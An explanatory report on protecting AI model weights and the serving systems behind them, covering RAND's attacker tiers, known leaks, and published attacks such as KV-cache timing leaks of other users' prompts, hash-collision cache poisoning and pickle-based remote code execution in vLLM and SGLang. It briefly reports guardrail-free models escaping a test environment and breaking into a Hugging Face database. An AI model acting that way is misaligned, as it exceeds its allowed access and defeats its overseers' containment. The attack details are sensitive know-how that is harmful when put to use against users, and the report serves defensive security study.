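# Security of AI model weights and the systems that serve them

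## What model weights are, who would steal them, and what has been stolen so far

A generative AI model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or sound and computes a reply using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, computers run the function on an enormous number of examples, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Some developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on machines they own or rent, and sell only the models' outputs. Weight security is the effort to keep the weights of such closed models private while millions of people use them.

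### The file and what it is worth

On disk, the weights are one or more files of numbers arranged in grids, with a label for the part of the model each grid belongs to. They contain no sentences and no rules that a person could read. Their size follows from a multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter is one learned number. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at 8 bits per parameter, 2 TB at 16 bits, and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Developers often serve a model at fewer bits than they trained it with because a smaller file is cheaper to run, although this reduces quality somewhat. A thief who can run programs on a system with access to the weights can also reduce the number of bits before copying them out, and so transfer less data than the developer's own file contains.

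Model weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Nevo and colleagues estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. These figures date from 2024, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if they have changed considerably. A thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, and hardware to run it on. Nevo and colleagues think an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

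The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Many of these, such as filters, usage logs and the power to close an account, are on the developer's servers rather than in the model. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which the thief can remove with further training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported them. Anthropic could do so in part because Claude runs on a closed system that it oversees. The security researcher Justin Cappos told CBS News that "those safeguards are gone" when people run models for themselves. He was talking about published models, but the same applies to a stolen copy.

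How much a theft matters depends on what the thief could have downloaded for free. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but claims it beats some closed models at particular tasks. If open models matched the best closed ones, a stolen closed model would be worth little. Nevo and colleagues accept this point and exclude models with published weights from their analysis.

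Weights are also much larger than most trade secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and a later RAND report on protecting "algorithmic insights", the ideas behind better training, lists 44 ways to attack them. The size of weights helps the defender, because nobody can memorise a terabyte, and moving a file that large takes time and shows up in network traffic. It also helps that hardly anyone who uses the weights needs to read them. A researcher or customer can send an input and receive an output through an interface that offers no way to copy the file.

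But a model earns money only while it is running, so a company has to keep the weights loaded around the clock on machines that answer requests from the internet. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the machine copies the weights into the memory of its accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic) when the service starts, and keeps them there, unchanged, until the service stops. The weights are unencrypted in this memory, even on chips with hardware protection switched on, because the chip reads them at every step and decrypting them each time would slow the computation too much.

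### From training run to public service

The number of people and machines that can access a model's weights changes considerably over its life. During training, the system periodically saves a full copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The engineers who run the training and the administrators of the computing cluster and its storage can access these copies. Jain and colleagues regard training as the better-guarded phase because the weights keep changing and stay within a few tightly managed clusters.

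The finished checkpoint then goes into storage, where anyone with the right credentials or control of the storage system can copy it. Stray copies are another weakness. Nevo and colleagues list "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as a route of attack, and estimate that a state intelligence service would have a better than 80 percent chance of exploiting them at an ordinary technology company.

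In the next stage, research and evaluation, staff adjust the model and test what it can do. Evaluators often work with "helpful-only" variants that lack the public version's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*. A malicious employee at this stage could give a foreign government the weights of such a variant, which it could use without first having to remove refusals. The model being tested may also escape its test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that guardrail-free versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident did not involve weight theft, but an environment that fails to contain a model's actions can't be assumed to keep files secure.

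To serve a model to the public, the developer copies the checkpoint onto many machines, often rented and in other companies' data centres. This extends potential access beyond the developer's own operations staff to the cloud company's technicians. Jain and colleagues add other customers of the same cloud, who may share networks or hardware with the model. Their evidence is mostly laboratory demonstrations, and they are proposing a defence against these same intruders, so it is better evidence that such attacks are possible than that they are common. At this stage, ordinary users should have access only to the model's answers.

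Some developers also let another organisation run the model on its own premises. That organisation then holds the file, and the developer has to rely on its security and good faith.

### Four kinds of harm

Most of the literature focuses on theft of the file, in which someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere. The harm is nearly irreversible because the owner cannot recall a copy and the thief can make more.

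A rival can also reproduce much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by sending it many questions and learning from the answers. This is called model extraction, or distillation when the rival trains a second model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights does not prevent extraction, because the rival needs only the answers that the developer sells.

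An attacker who tampers with a model's weights changes the numbers in the file rather than stealing it. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, this can make the model's output wrong and, in extreme cases, dangerous. It harms the model's users, who have no obvious way to notice the change. Nobody can spot a few changed values by reading through a trillion of them, but the developer can check for tampering by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the original.

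Finally, an intruder may want the machines rather than the model, either for their computing power or for the data that passes through them. In the closest public example, attackers stole users' prompts for months from three companies that host models for others, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such hosts, responded by removing 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for a promise of zero data retention.

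An attacker can do several of these things in one break-in, since controlling a serving machine may let them both read its traffic and copy its files. The defences still differ, and the RAND framework covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights.

### The attackers and their means

Nevo and colleagues (RAND, 2024) sort attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by what they can spend on a single operation. Each class includes the abilities of those below it. For each class, they define a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system should withstand attackers in that class.

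| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers firing at random | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most professional opportunistic efforts |
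| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, the company's own staff | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access | SL3: likely thwarts crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | SL4: likely thwarts most standard operations by such institutions |
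| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: withstands those top-priority operations |

OC4 attackers have a greater advantage over OC3 attackers than their budgets alone would give them. They can intercept communications and have legal cover at home, and the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

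The same report lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system itself (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether (3)
- attacks specific to AI, including extraction and distillation (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
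- unauthorised physical access (7)
- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

Many of the technical vectors exploit flaws in software. A publicly known flaw receives an identifier called a CVE (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. The base score reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much control it gives them. It doesn't account for what the affected machine holds, so a flaw with a middling score on a server with the weights loaded may be more urgent than one with a high score on a machine that runs the office printers. A zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed, typically has no CVE when attackers first use it.

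For each attack vector, Nevo and colleagues score every attacker class from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The scores differ widely between classes on some vectors but little on others, such as social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), where even amateurs score 3.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
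| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting one's own agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Based on these numbers, a company worried only about criminals could pay little attention to planted job applicants, but a company worried about a determined state would have to assume that a planted applicant will succeed.

The scores are expert judgments rather than measurements. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and chose scores roughly in the middle of their opinions. Most of the specialists commented on fewer than half of the vectors. They agreed more about weaker attackers than about stronger ones, and disagreed especially about stronger attackers' physical and human methods. The report also gives inconsistent counts of the vectors open to states but to no other attackers. The count is about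 a dozen in the summary and eight in the fifth chapter, while counting from the scores themselves gives nine.

Each score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 defences. "Success" means progress towards the weights, which may fall well short of obtaining them. Ten independent attempts at 20 percent each would give an almost 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

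The scores are probably also out of date, because they describe 2024 and measure attackers largely by headcount and money. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). If a model can do work that once took a team of experienced people, an attacker with an OC2 budget may have some of the abilities that the interviewed experts attributed only to OC3.

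### The public record

The best-known loss of weights began in February 2023, when Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. By early March someone had put the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a model then circulating online was a leak of his company's work, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks came from among the people who had received the weights legitimately, not from a break-in. Nevo and colleagues are referring to these two cases when they write of one known instance, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

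Court cases have involved secrets related to model weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took files describing Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres, not a trained model. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential material as he left for a job at OpenAI.

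By December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking in and stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, the event the whole field worries about. Intrusions have reached other systems at AI developers, as in the Hacktron test at OpenAI. thezvi, in *AI #192*, reports that security testers also got into Anthropic's internal chat system, Slack, through flaws in third-party software, and adds that friendly testers account for most of the important recent hacks. An attacker might search source code and chat logs for passwords and for descriptions of the systems that hold the weights, and "exploitation of exposed credentials" scores 3 even for amateurs.

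The lack of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The LLaMA leak became known because someone posted the files publicly. An intelligence service that stole a model would have every reason to use it in secret. Nevo and colleagues note that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undetected for years. Several of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

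Assessments of the companies' defences might fill part of this gap, but those made public so far are second-hand. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same finding as below SL3. In either case, routine operations by a capable state would overcome both companies' defences. The finding comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

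## How a model is served to many users, and what scaling exposes

A customer's question passes through several programs before it reaches a machine that holds the weights, and the reply passes through more on its way back. A company with millions of customers runs this system on thousands of machines, and keeps its prices down by having customers share the machines and sometimes the stored results of earlier work. Adding machines creates more copies of the weights, and sharing gives customers ways to learn about each other.

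### The path of a request

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guide from the American standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone faces the outside world, the computing zone runs the models, the storage zone holds the files, and administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone.

A request first reaches a gateway in the access zone. The gateway checks the customer's credentials, counts their tokens and rejects requests from anyone over their limit. It may also screen the prompt for forbidden content. A router, often part of the same software, then sends the request to one of several replicas, each a machine or group of machines that runs a complete copy of the model.

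On the replica, a serving framework handles requests from many customers at once. Much of this software is open source. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) searched public code on GitHub and found that vLLM was the most widely used of the five frameworks studied. Large developers use the same programs. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek among the users of vLLM, and xAI and Microsoft Azure among those of SGLang. Attackers can therefore study much of the code around a commercial model on their own computers, although the company may have modified it.

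The framework's scheduler picks which waiting requests to run next. For each one, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill, which produces the first token of the reply. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, in a phase called decode.

Every new token depends on all the text before it. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values. Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, give the standard formula:

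Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into grids, d is the length of one key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one. Each new token has a new query, but the keys and values of the old tokens stay the same, so the framework keeps them in the accelerator's memory, in a store called the KV cache.

An output filter may then check the reply before the gateway passes it to the customer. Each step relies on the others working correctly, and an intruder would gain something different at each.

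| Step | What the rest of the system trusts it to do | What an intruder there could read or change |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Identify customers, enforce limits, keep logs | Prompts, replies and access keys; could pose as any customer or delete the logs |
| Router | Send requests only to genuine replicas | Prompts; could divert them to another machine or a different model |
| Scheduler | Keep customers' requests apart | All text on the replica; could send one customer's reply to another |
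| Prefill and decode | Run the right model, unaltered | The weights themselves, and all text; could alter both |
| KV cache | Return stored results only for matching text | Material from which to infer prompts; could change what the model works from |
| Output filter | Stop forbidden replies | Replies; could rewrite them or let everything through |

An intruder at the gateway still has to get further into the system to copy the weights. The components inside the replica are much less separated from each other. The scheduler usually runs on the same machine as the programs that operate the accelerators, so an attacker who takes over one can often take over the rest.

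Attackers may also bypass the request path by going through a server's baseboard management controller. This small extra processor lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely, and it works independently of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn of known flaws in these controllers, some of which give an outsider full remote access. Attackers could therefore steal the weights through the maintenance network even if the developer has secured its gateway perfectly.

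### How operators cut costs, and what it exposes

An accelerator can read the weights once and produce a token for each of many customers, so the framework processes their requests in batches. Older, static batching waited for the whole batch to finish before starting another, while continuous batching lets a new request join as soon as there is room. Batching puts unrelated customers' text in the memory of one program, where a programming error could send one customer's reply to another. A customer whose prompts need a lot of computation can also slow down everyone else.

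Large models don't fit on one accelerator, so operators split the weights between several, which exchange intermediate results. Splitting the weights gives some protection, since someone who could read only one accelerator's memory would get only part of the model. But the programs running the different parts have to accept messages from each other, and some frameworks have handled those messages unsafely.

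Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate machines. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decode depends more on memory speed, so an operator can buy different amounts of hardware for each. Both groups of machines need the weights. The prefill machines must also send the KV cache over the network to the decode machines, which gives an eavesdropper a new target. The cache contains no readable text, but someone with a captured cache and a copy of the model could test guesses at what the customer wrote, because the same text on the same model produces the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) is about such privacy risks.

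When demand for a chatbot rises during the day, orchestration software such as Kubernetes can start new replicas automatically. Because no engineer is there to type in a password, the system has to give each new machine permission to fetch the weights, along with the decryption key if the stored file is encrypted. An attacker who can pass off their own machine as a new replica receives the weights and the key, unless the developer checks what the machine is running before releasing the key.

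When one cloud company runs out of accelerators, a developer may rent from several. Each has its own administrators, login system and hardware suppliers, and the developer will probably keep a copy of the weights in each cloud to avoid slow transfers. The weights are only as safe as the least secure of these clouds. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" between customers who want privacy, model owners who want to protect their weights, and operators who have to guard against malicious code from either.

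### A thousand complete copies

Consider a model whose weights take up 1 TB. A common kind of server has eight accelerators with 141 GB of memory each:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

1,128 GB − 1,000 GB = 128 GB

The model fits on one machine, with 125 GB of weights on each accelerator, and leaves about 128 GB for KV caches and other working data. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a KV cache takes roughly 1 MB per token. At that rate, the machine could hold about 128,000 tokens, or 64 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. Newer models need considerably less because groups of query heads share the same keys and values, but memory still limits how many customers a machine can serve.

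Suppose the developer needs a thousand such replicas. It now has a thousand complete copies of the weights on 8,000 accelerators, and a thief needs only one copy. If each machine had an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of a break-in that reached its weights, the chance of at least one in the fleet would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The 0.1 percent figure is made up, and the machines' risks aren't really independent. The machines run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and one update can fix it everywhere. An attacker who knows of such a flaw can attack whichever machine has the weakest monitoring.

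The fleet also makes large transfers of weights routine. When the developer releases a new version, the thousand replicas together fetch a petabyte. A replica with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection needs at least 80 seconds to load its terabyte, and a slower connection would make customers wait longer. Because these transfers are so common, someone watching the internal network would have trouble telling a theft from a restart. Limits on outgoing traffic are easier to apply where data leaves the data center, since customers need only text.

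### Reading other customers' prompts

Many requests begin with the same words. An app that helps with tax returns, for example, puts the same instructions, called a system prompt, before every customer's question. A framework can save work by computing the keys and values for those instructions once and reusing them for everyone. It can reuse them only up to the first token that differs, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. vLLM and SGLang support this technique, called prefix caching, and Wu, Ying and colleagues report that it is on by default in the commercial services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

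If the framework has already processed the beginning of a prompt, the reply starts sooner. A customer who measures the delay can find out whether someone else recently sent text that begins the same way. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reported that such timing differences could expose confidential system prompts and other people's questions. According to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), an attacker can recover part or all of a user's text with enough attempts.

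Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested a variant that relies on the order of replies rather than their speed. SGLang's scheduler gave priority to requests that matched more of the cache, because this saves computation. An attacker with an ordinary account could therefore guess the next token of another user's prompt and tell from the order of the replies whether the guess was right. A language model on the attacker's own machine suggested likely tokens. The attacker recovered the prompt by repeating this process token by token.

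The experiment used a single accelerator with 80 GB of memory and Llama2-13B, a fairly small open model. In the hardest version, the attacker knew nothing about the prompts in advance.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Not recovered | Average guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with blanks to fill in | 180 | 56 | 102 | 22 | 4,843 |
| Role-playing instructions | 153 | 120 | 33 | 0 | 1,502 |
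| Single instructions | 1,000 | 899 | 101 | 0 | 2,183 |

Wu, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95 percent for this version, but they count partial recoveries as successes. The attacker recovered the full text of 31 percent of the fill-in templates, 78 percent of the role-playing prompts and 90 percent of the single instructions. Most of the difficulty came from unusual words. More than 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but the first part of "Frankish" took 4,093.

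An attacker who already knows the template does much better, completely recovering 170 of the 180 fill-in prompts in the experiment. One template had blanks for the user's gender, age, weight and height, and 60 guesses were enough to obtain all four. This is the most worrying result, because customers of the same app usually share a template and the blanks contain the private information.

The attack would be harder to carry out on a large commercial service. The published counts leave out the filler requests that the method needs. The simulated victims sent 40 requests every three hours, which was then the limit for ChatGPT users. An attacker under the same limit would need almost a week to make 2,183 guesses, and the cache would probably have discarded the prompt long before then. However, business customers often have much higher limits, and an attacker can open several accounts.

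The attacker also has to reach the replica that holds the victim's cache. With a thousand replicas and random routing, most guesses would go to the wrong one. But a router that sends similar requests to the same replica to make caching more effective would also help the attacker. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not test this on a public cloud. They reported their findings to SGLang, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, and by publication only ByteDance had acknowledged the problem.

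### Planting false results in a cache

Someone who shares a cache may also be able to put misleading material into it. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined this in a separate study, mainly using vLLM and GPTCache, a program that stores complete answers.

vLLM labels each block of text with a hash so that it can quickly find the keys and values it has already computed for that block. Two different blocks should almost never get the same label, but the tested version used a fast hash function that offered little protection against someone deliberately constructing a match. An attacker could store the keys and values for one text under a label that also matched a second text. When a victim sent the second text, the model worked from the keys and values of the first.

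The search for a match took about 30 minutes on two ordinary processor cores and cost about five cents. The planted results then worked every time. In one test, a model reviewing code missed a malicious software package because the cache supplied the results for harmless code instead.

vLLM computed an image's label from its pixels but ignored its width and height, so a photograph and an unrecognisably stretched version of it got the same label. The researchers set up a moderation system to reject pictures of dogs for an imaginary cat lovers' club. They first sent the stretched version of a dog photograph, which the model accepted, and the original then passed too.

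GPTCache returns a stored answer whenever a new question is similar enough to an old one, so the model doesn't have to run. The researchers filled it with answers that recommended a competitor's product, then sent 100 customer-service questions about cancelling a subscription. At the default setting, GPTCache returned planted answers to 66 percent of the questions on average, and to 72 percent at most. (The study's introduction gives 75 percent, which doesn't match its results.) Generating 500 planted entries cost 75 cents.

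None of this gives the attacker the weights, but it shows how programs designed to save time can undermine a model whose weights are intact. A fingerprint check on the weights file would not detect this. Wu, Ying and colleagues could not examine the caches of closed services such as OpenAI's, whose hash functions are unknown, and they assumed that the attacker could send unlimited requests.

Fixing the hash problem takes little extra computation. Adding a secret random number to the calculation would raise the cost of finding a match to an estimated $88 million. A stronger hash function, SHA-256, adds only 100 to 200 billionths of a second per token. vLLM introduced both as options, so an installation's safety depended on its settings. For stored answers, a second model that checked each match cut the share of planted answers that got through from 66 to 27 percent, but it delayed replies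 by 0.2 to 3 seconds, which is a long time for a feature meant to make replies faster.

### What it costs to keep caches apart

The most direct protection against prompt leaks is to stop sharing caches between customers. A framework can include the customer's identifier when it calculates each label, so two customers who send the same text get different labels. This also makes it harder for an attacker to plant results for another customer, as long as the hash function is strong enough that the attacker can't construct a matching label.

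Storing a system prompt separately for each customer uses more memory and repeats work. On the machine described above, at 1 MB per token, a shared copy of a 2,000-token system prompt takes up 2 GB. Separate copies for 64 customers would fill the entire 128 GB before any of them had asked a question. In practice, the framework would discard some copies and recompute them when the customer returned, which makes replies slower.

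A middle course is to isolate only the parts of the cache that seem risky. Researchers who tested such a system reported in March 2026 that it reused up to 70 percent more cached work than defences that isolate every user, with up to 30 percent lower latency. These are best-case figures from the people proposing the system, but they suggest that full isolation is expensive enough that a company with thin margins would hesitate to use it.

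Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper measures. The scheduler could give priority only to requests that match several more tokens than the others, so an attacker would have to guess all of those tokens at once. Operators could also limit how many requests a customer sends and which settings they control. These measures make an attack harder without ruling it out. That may be enough for prompts about recipes or homework, but separate caches seem worth the expense for medical or legal text.

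### Identifying the software from its answers

An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in a serving framework must first know which framework a company uses. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) found in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* that a model's answers can reveal the framework.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In one example, a calculation whose exact answer is 1 came to about 0.99999994 on one type of NVIDIA accelerator and 0.99999905 on another. A language model performs billions of such operations, and the differences sometimes change a word in its output. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same model gave "yes" a probability of 38 percent on one system and 56 percent on another.

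Wimbauer and colleagues built 30 systems from different combinations of framework, accelerator and attention library (the code that computes the formula above). They sent each system prompts chosen to bring out the differences, such as close yes-or-no questions and requests to repeat a sentence 100 times, and trained a classifier on the answers. The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token.

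| Component | Options | Accuracy from guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving framework | 4 | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention library | 6 | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| Accelerator | 3 | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

At temperature zero, the attacker could identify all three components with as few as 113 prompts. At higher temperatures, the attacker had to repeat each prompt, though accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 repetitions.

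The method works only if the attacker already knows the model and its system prompt, and can build a copy of every candidate system to collect training data. Wimbauer and colleagues accept that this is infeasible for the private software of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They tested only small models, with three to seven billion parameters. Their results apply best to companies that host open models with standard software, which should assume that attackers can find out what they run. Adding noise to the answers would hide the differences but make the answers less reliable. An attacker can get around limits on the number of prompts by using several accounts. Installing security updates quickly is more useful than trying to keep the framework's name secret.

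### Containers on shared accelerators

Cloud companies often put several customers' programs on one machine, and may divide a single accelerator among them. They commonly separate the programs with containers, which package each program with the files it needs. The operating system limits what each program can access and how much of the machine it can use.

All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which separates customers more strongly but uses more memory and makes start-up slower. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which a customer's program escapes its container or virtual machine and reaches the host or other customers' programs.

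Accelerators make containers harder to secure. To use an NVIDIA accelerator, a program in a container needs access to the host's device and drivers. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides this access while the container starts, and parts of the toolkit run with full administrator rights on the host.

In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a CVSS score of 9.0. A helper program that ran with the host's privileges accepted settings from the container it was preparing. Someone who supplied a malicious container could use those settings to run their own code on the host. On a shared machine, they could then have read or altered other customers' data and models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

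A cloud service that runs whatever containers its customers upload was directly exposed. A developer that runs only its own containers on machines it doesn't share was much safer, because an attacker would first have had to tamper with one of those containers. This is a good reason to rent whole machines for the most valuable weights.

Data can also leak between customers who use the same accelerator one after the other. If the operator doesn't clear the accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the previous one's data, according to Guo and Tomlinson. If the previous customer was running a private model, those remnants could include part of the model's weights.

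## Research code in production: flaws in serving software

vLLM and SGLang, the frameworks that many companies run on these machines, began as university projects. A research group typically uses such a program on its own cluster, where only colleagues can reach it and somebody in the group wrote every input. Under those conditions it is reasonable to let programs accept messages without a password, to send data in whatever format takes the least code, and to give every program full rights over the machine.

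A company that sells public access to an AI model needs programs that check who sent a message before acting on it (authentication) and data formats that can't carry commands. Each program should have only the rights its job requires (least privilege), so that an intruder who takes over one gains little else. The company has to install security updates quickly, and the software's maintainers need a way for outsiders to report flaws privately and get an answer.

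Many flaws in serving software come from code that still depends on research conditions after a company has opened it to untrusted users. It is harder to establish whether the flaws exist because the code began as research software.

### One flaw in six projects

In November 2025 Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, described the same dangerous pattern in six serving programs and named it ShadowMQ. The pattern combines two common tools, ZeroMQ and Pickle. ZeroMQ is a library that programs use to send each other messages, and by default it doesn't check who the sender is. Pickle is Python's built-in way of turning an object in memory into bytes and back.

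A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding a Python object, which can include calling any function with any arguments. Whoever writes the pickle can therefore choose what the receiving machine runs. Checking a pickled message after loading it is too late, because the commands run while Python reads it. Formats such as JSON hold only data such as text, numbers and lists, so a hostile message can contain wrong values but no commands.

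Pickle poses little risk between two programs that exchange data only with each other. But if a program unpickles data from a ZeroMQ port that outsiders can reach, they can execute code remotely. On a serving machine, that code would run on the same machine as the loaded weights.

Oligo first found the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. It then found nearly identical code in five other projects.

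| Project | CVE | What the maintainers did | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 | Fixed |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | Old engine still flawed |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Required each message to carry a code computed with a secret key | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
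| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format | Fixed |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Nothing | Unpatched |
| SGLang | None | Made partial changes | Incompletely fixed |

Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, while The Hacker News says vLLM avoided it by changing the default engine. The second description is more useful to operators, because anyone who switched back to the old engine restored the flaw. NVIDIA's fix still uses pickle, so its safety depends on keeping the key secret.

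Some of the projects copied the flaw from each other. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo found Meta's flaw first but documents no copying by vLLM or NVIDIA, so its evidence doesn't establish The Hacker News's claim that Meta's flaw was the root cause of the others. Programmers at vLLM and NVIDIA may have made the same mistake independently, because ZeroMQ's Python library offers a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

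Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to anyone on the internet, and says that some clearly belonged to production inference servers. Other software uses ZeroMQ too, so the number of vulnerable AI servers is unknown but probably much smaller.

### A year of repairs to SGLang

Researchers continued to find flaws in SGLang over the following year. On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, reported two more places where SGLang read pickles from an open port. Orca rated both flaws 9.8 out of 10. SGLang's image and video generation code opened the port on every network the machine was connected to and ignored the setting meant to restrict it. Ordinary text-only installations were safe from these two flaws, because the ports opened only if the operator switched on certain features. Orca counted more than 20 places in the code that read pickles.

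Stepansky also sent his report to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to software makers. CERT/CC tried to reach the maintainers, planned to ask CISA for help and drafted a patch. Orca had received no reply when it published its findings on 11 March.

Soon afterwards, on 27 March, the project merged *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026), which put a filter in front of pickle. CERT/CC now lists version 0.5.10 as the fix for the flaws Orca reported. But reviewers of the change said attackers could get around the filter, and assumed the ports would be on a private network anyway.

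In May, researchers at Antiproof published three further flaws, two of which again let strangers run code through unsafe deserialization. One of these depended on an option that was off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommended it for serving DeepSeek-R1. The maintainers again did not respond during coordination and gave CERT/CC no statement for its note on the three flaws (Cullen, 2026).

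In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described an open ZeroMQ port in another optional component. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack by then, but pickle was still the default. CERT/CC advised operators to switch it off.

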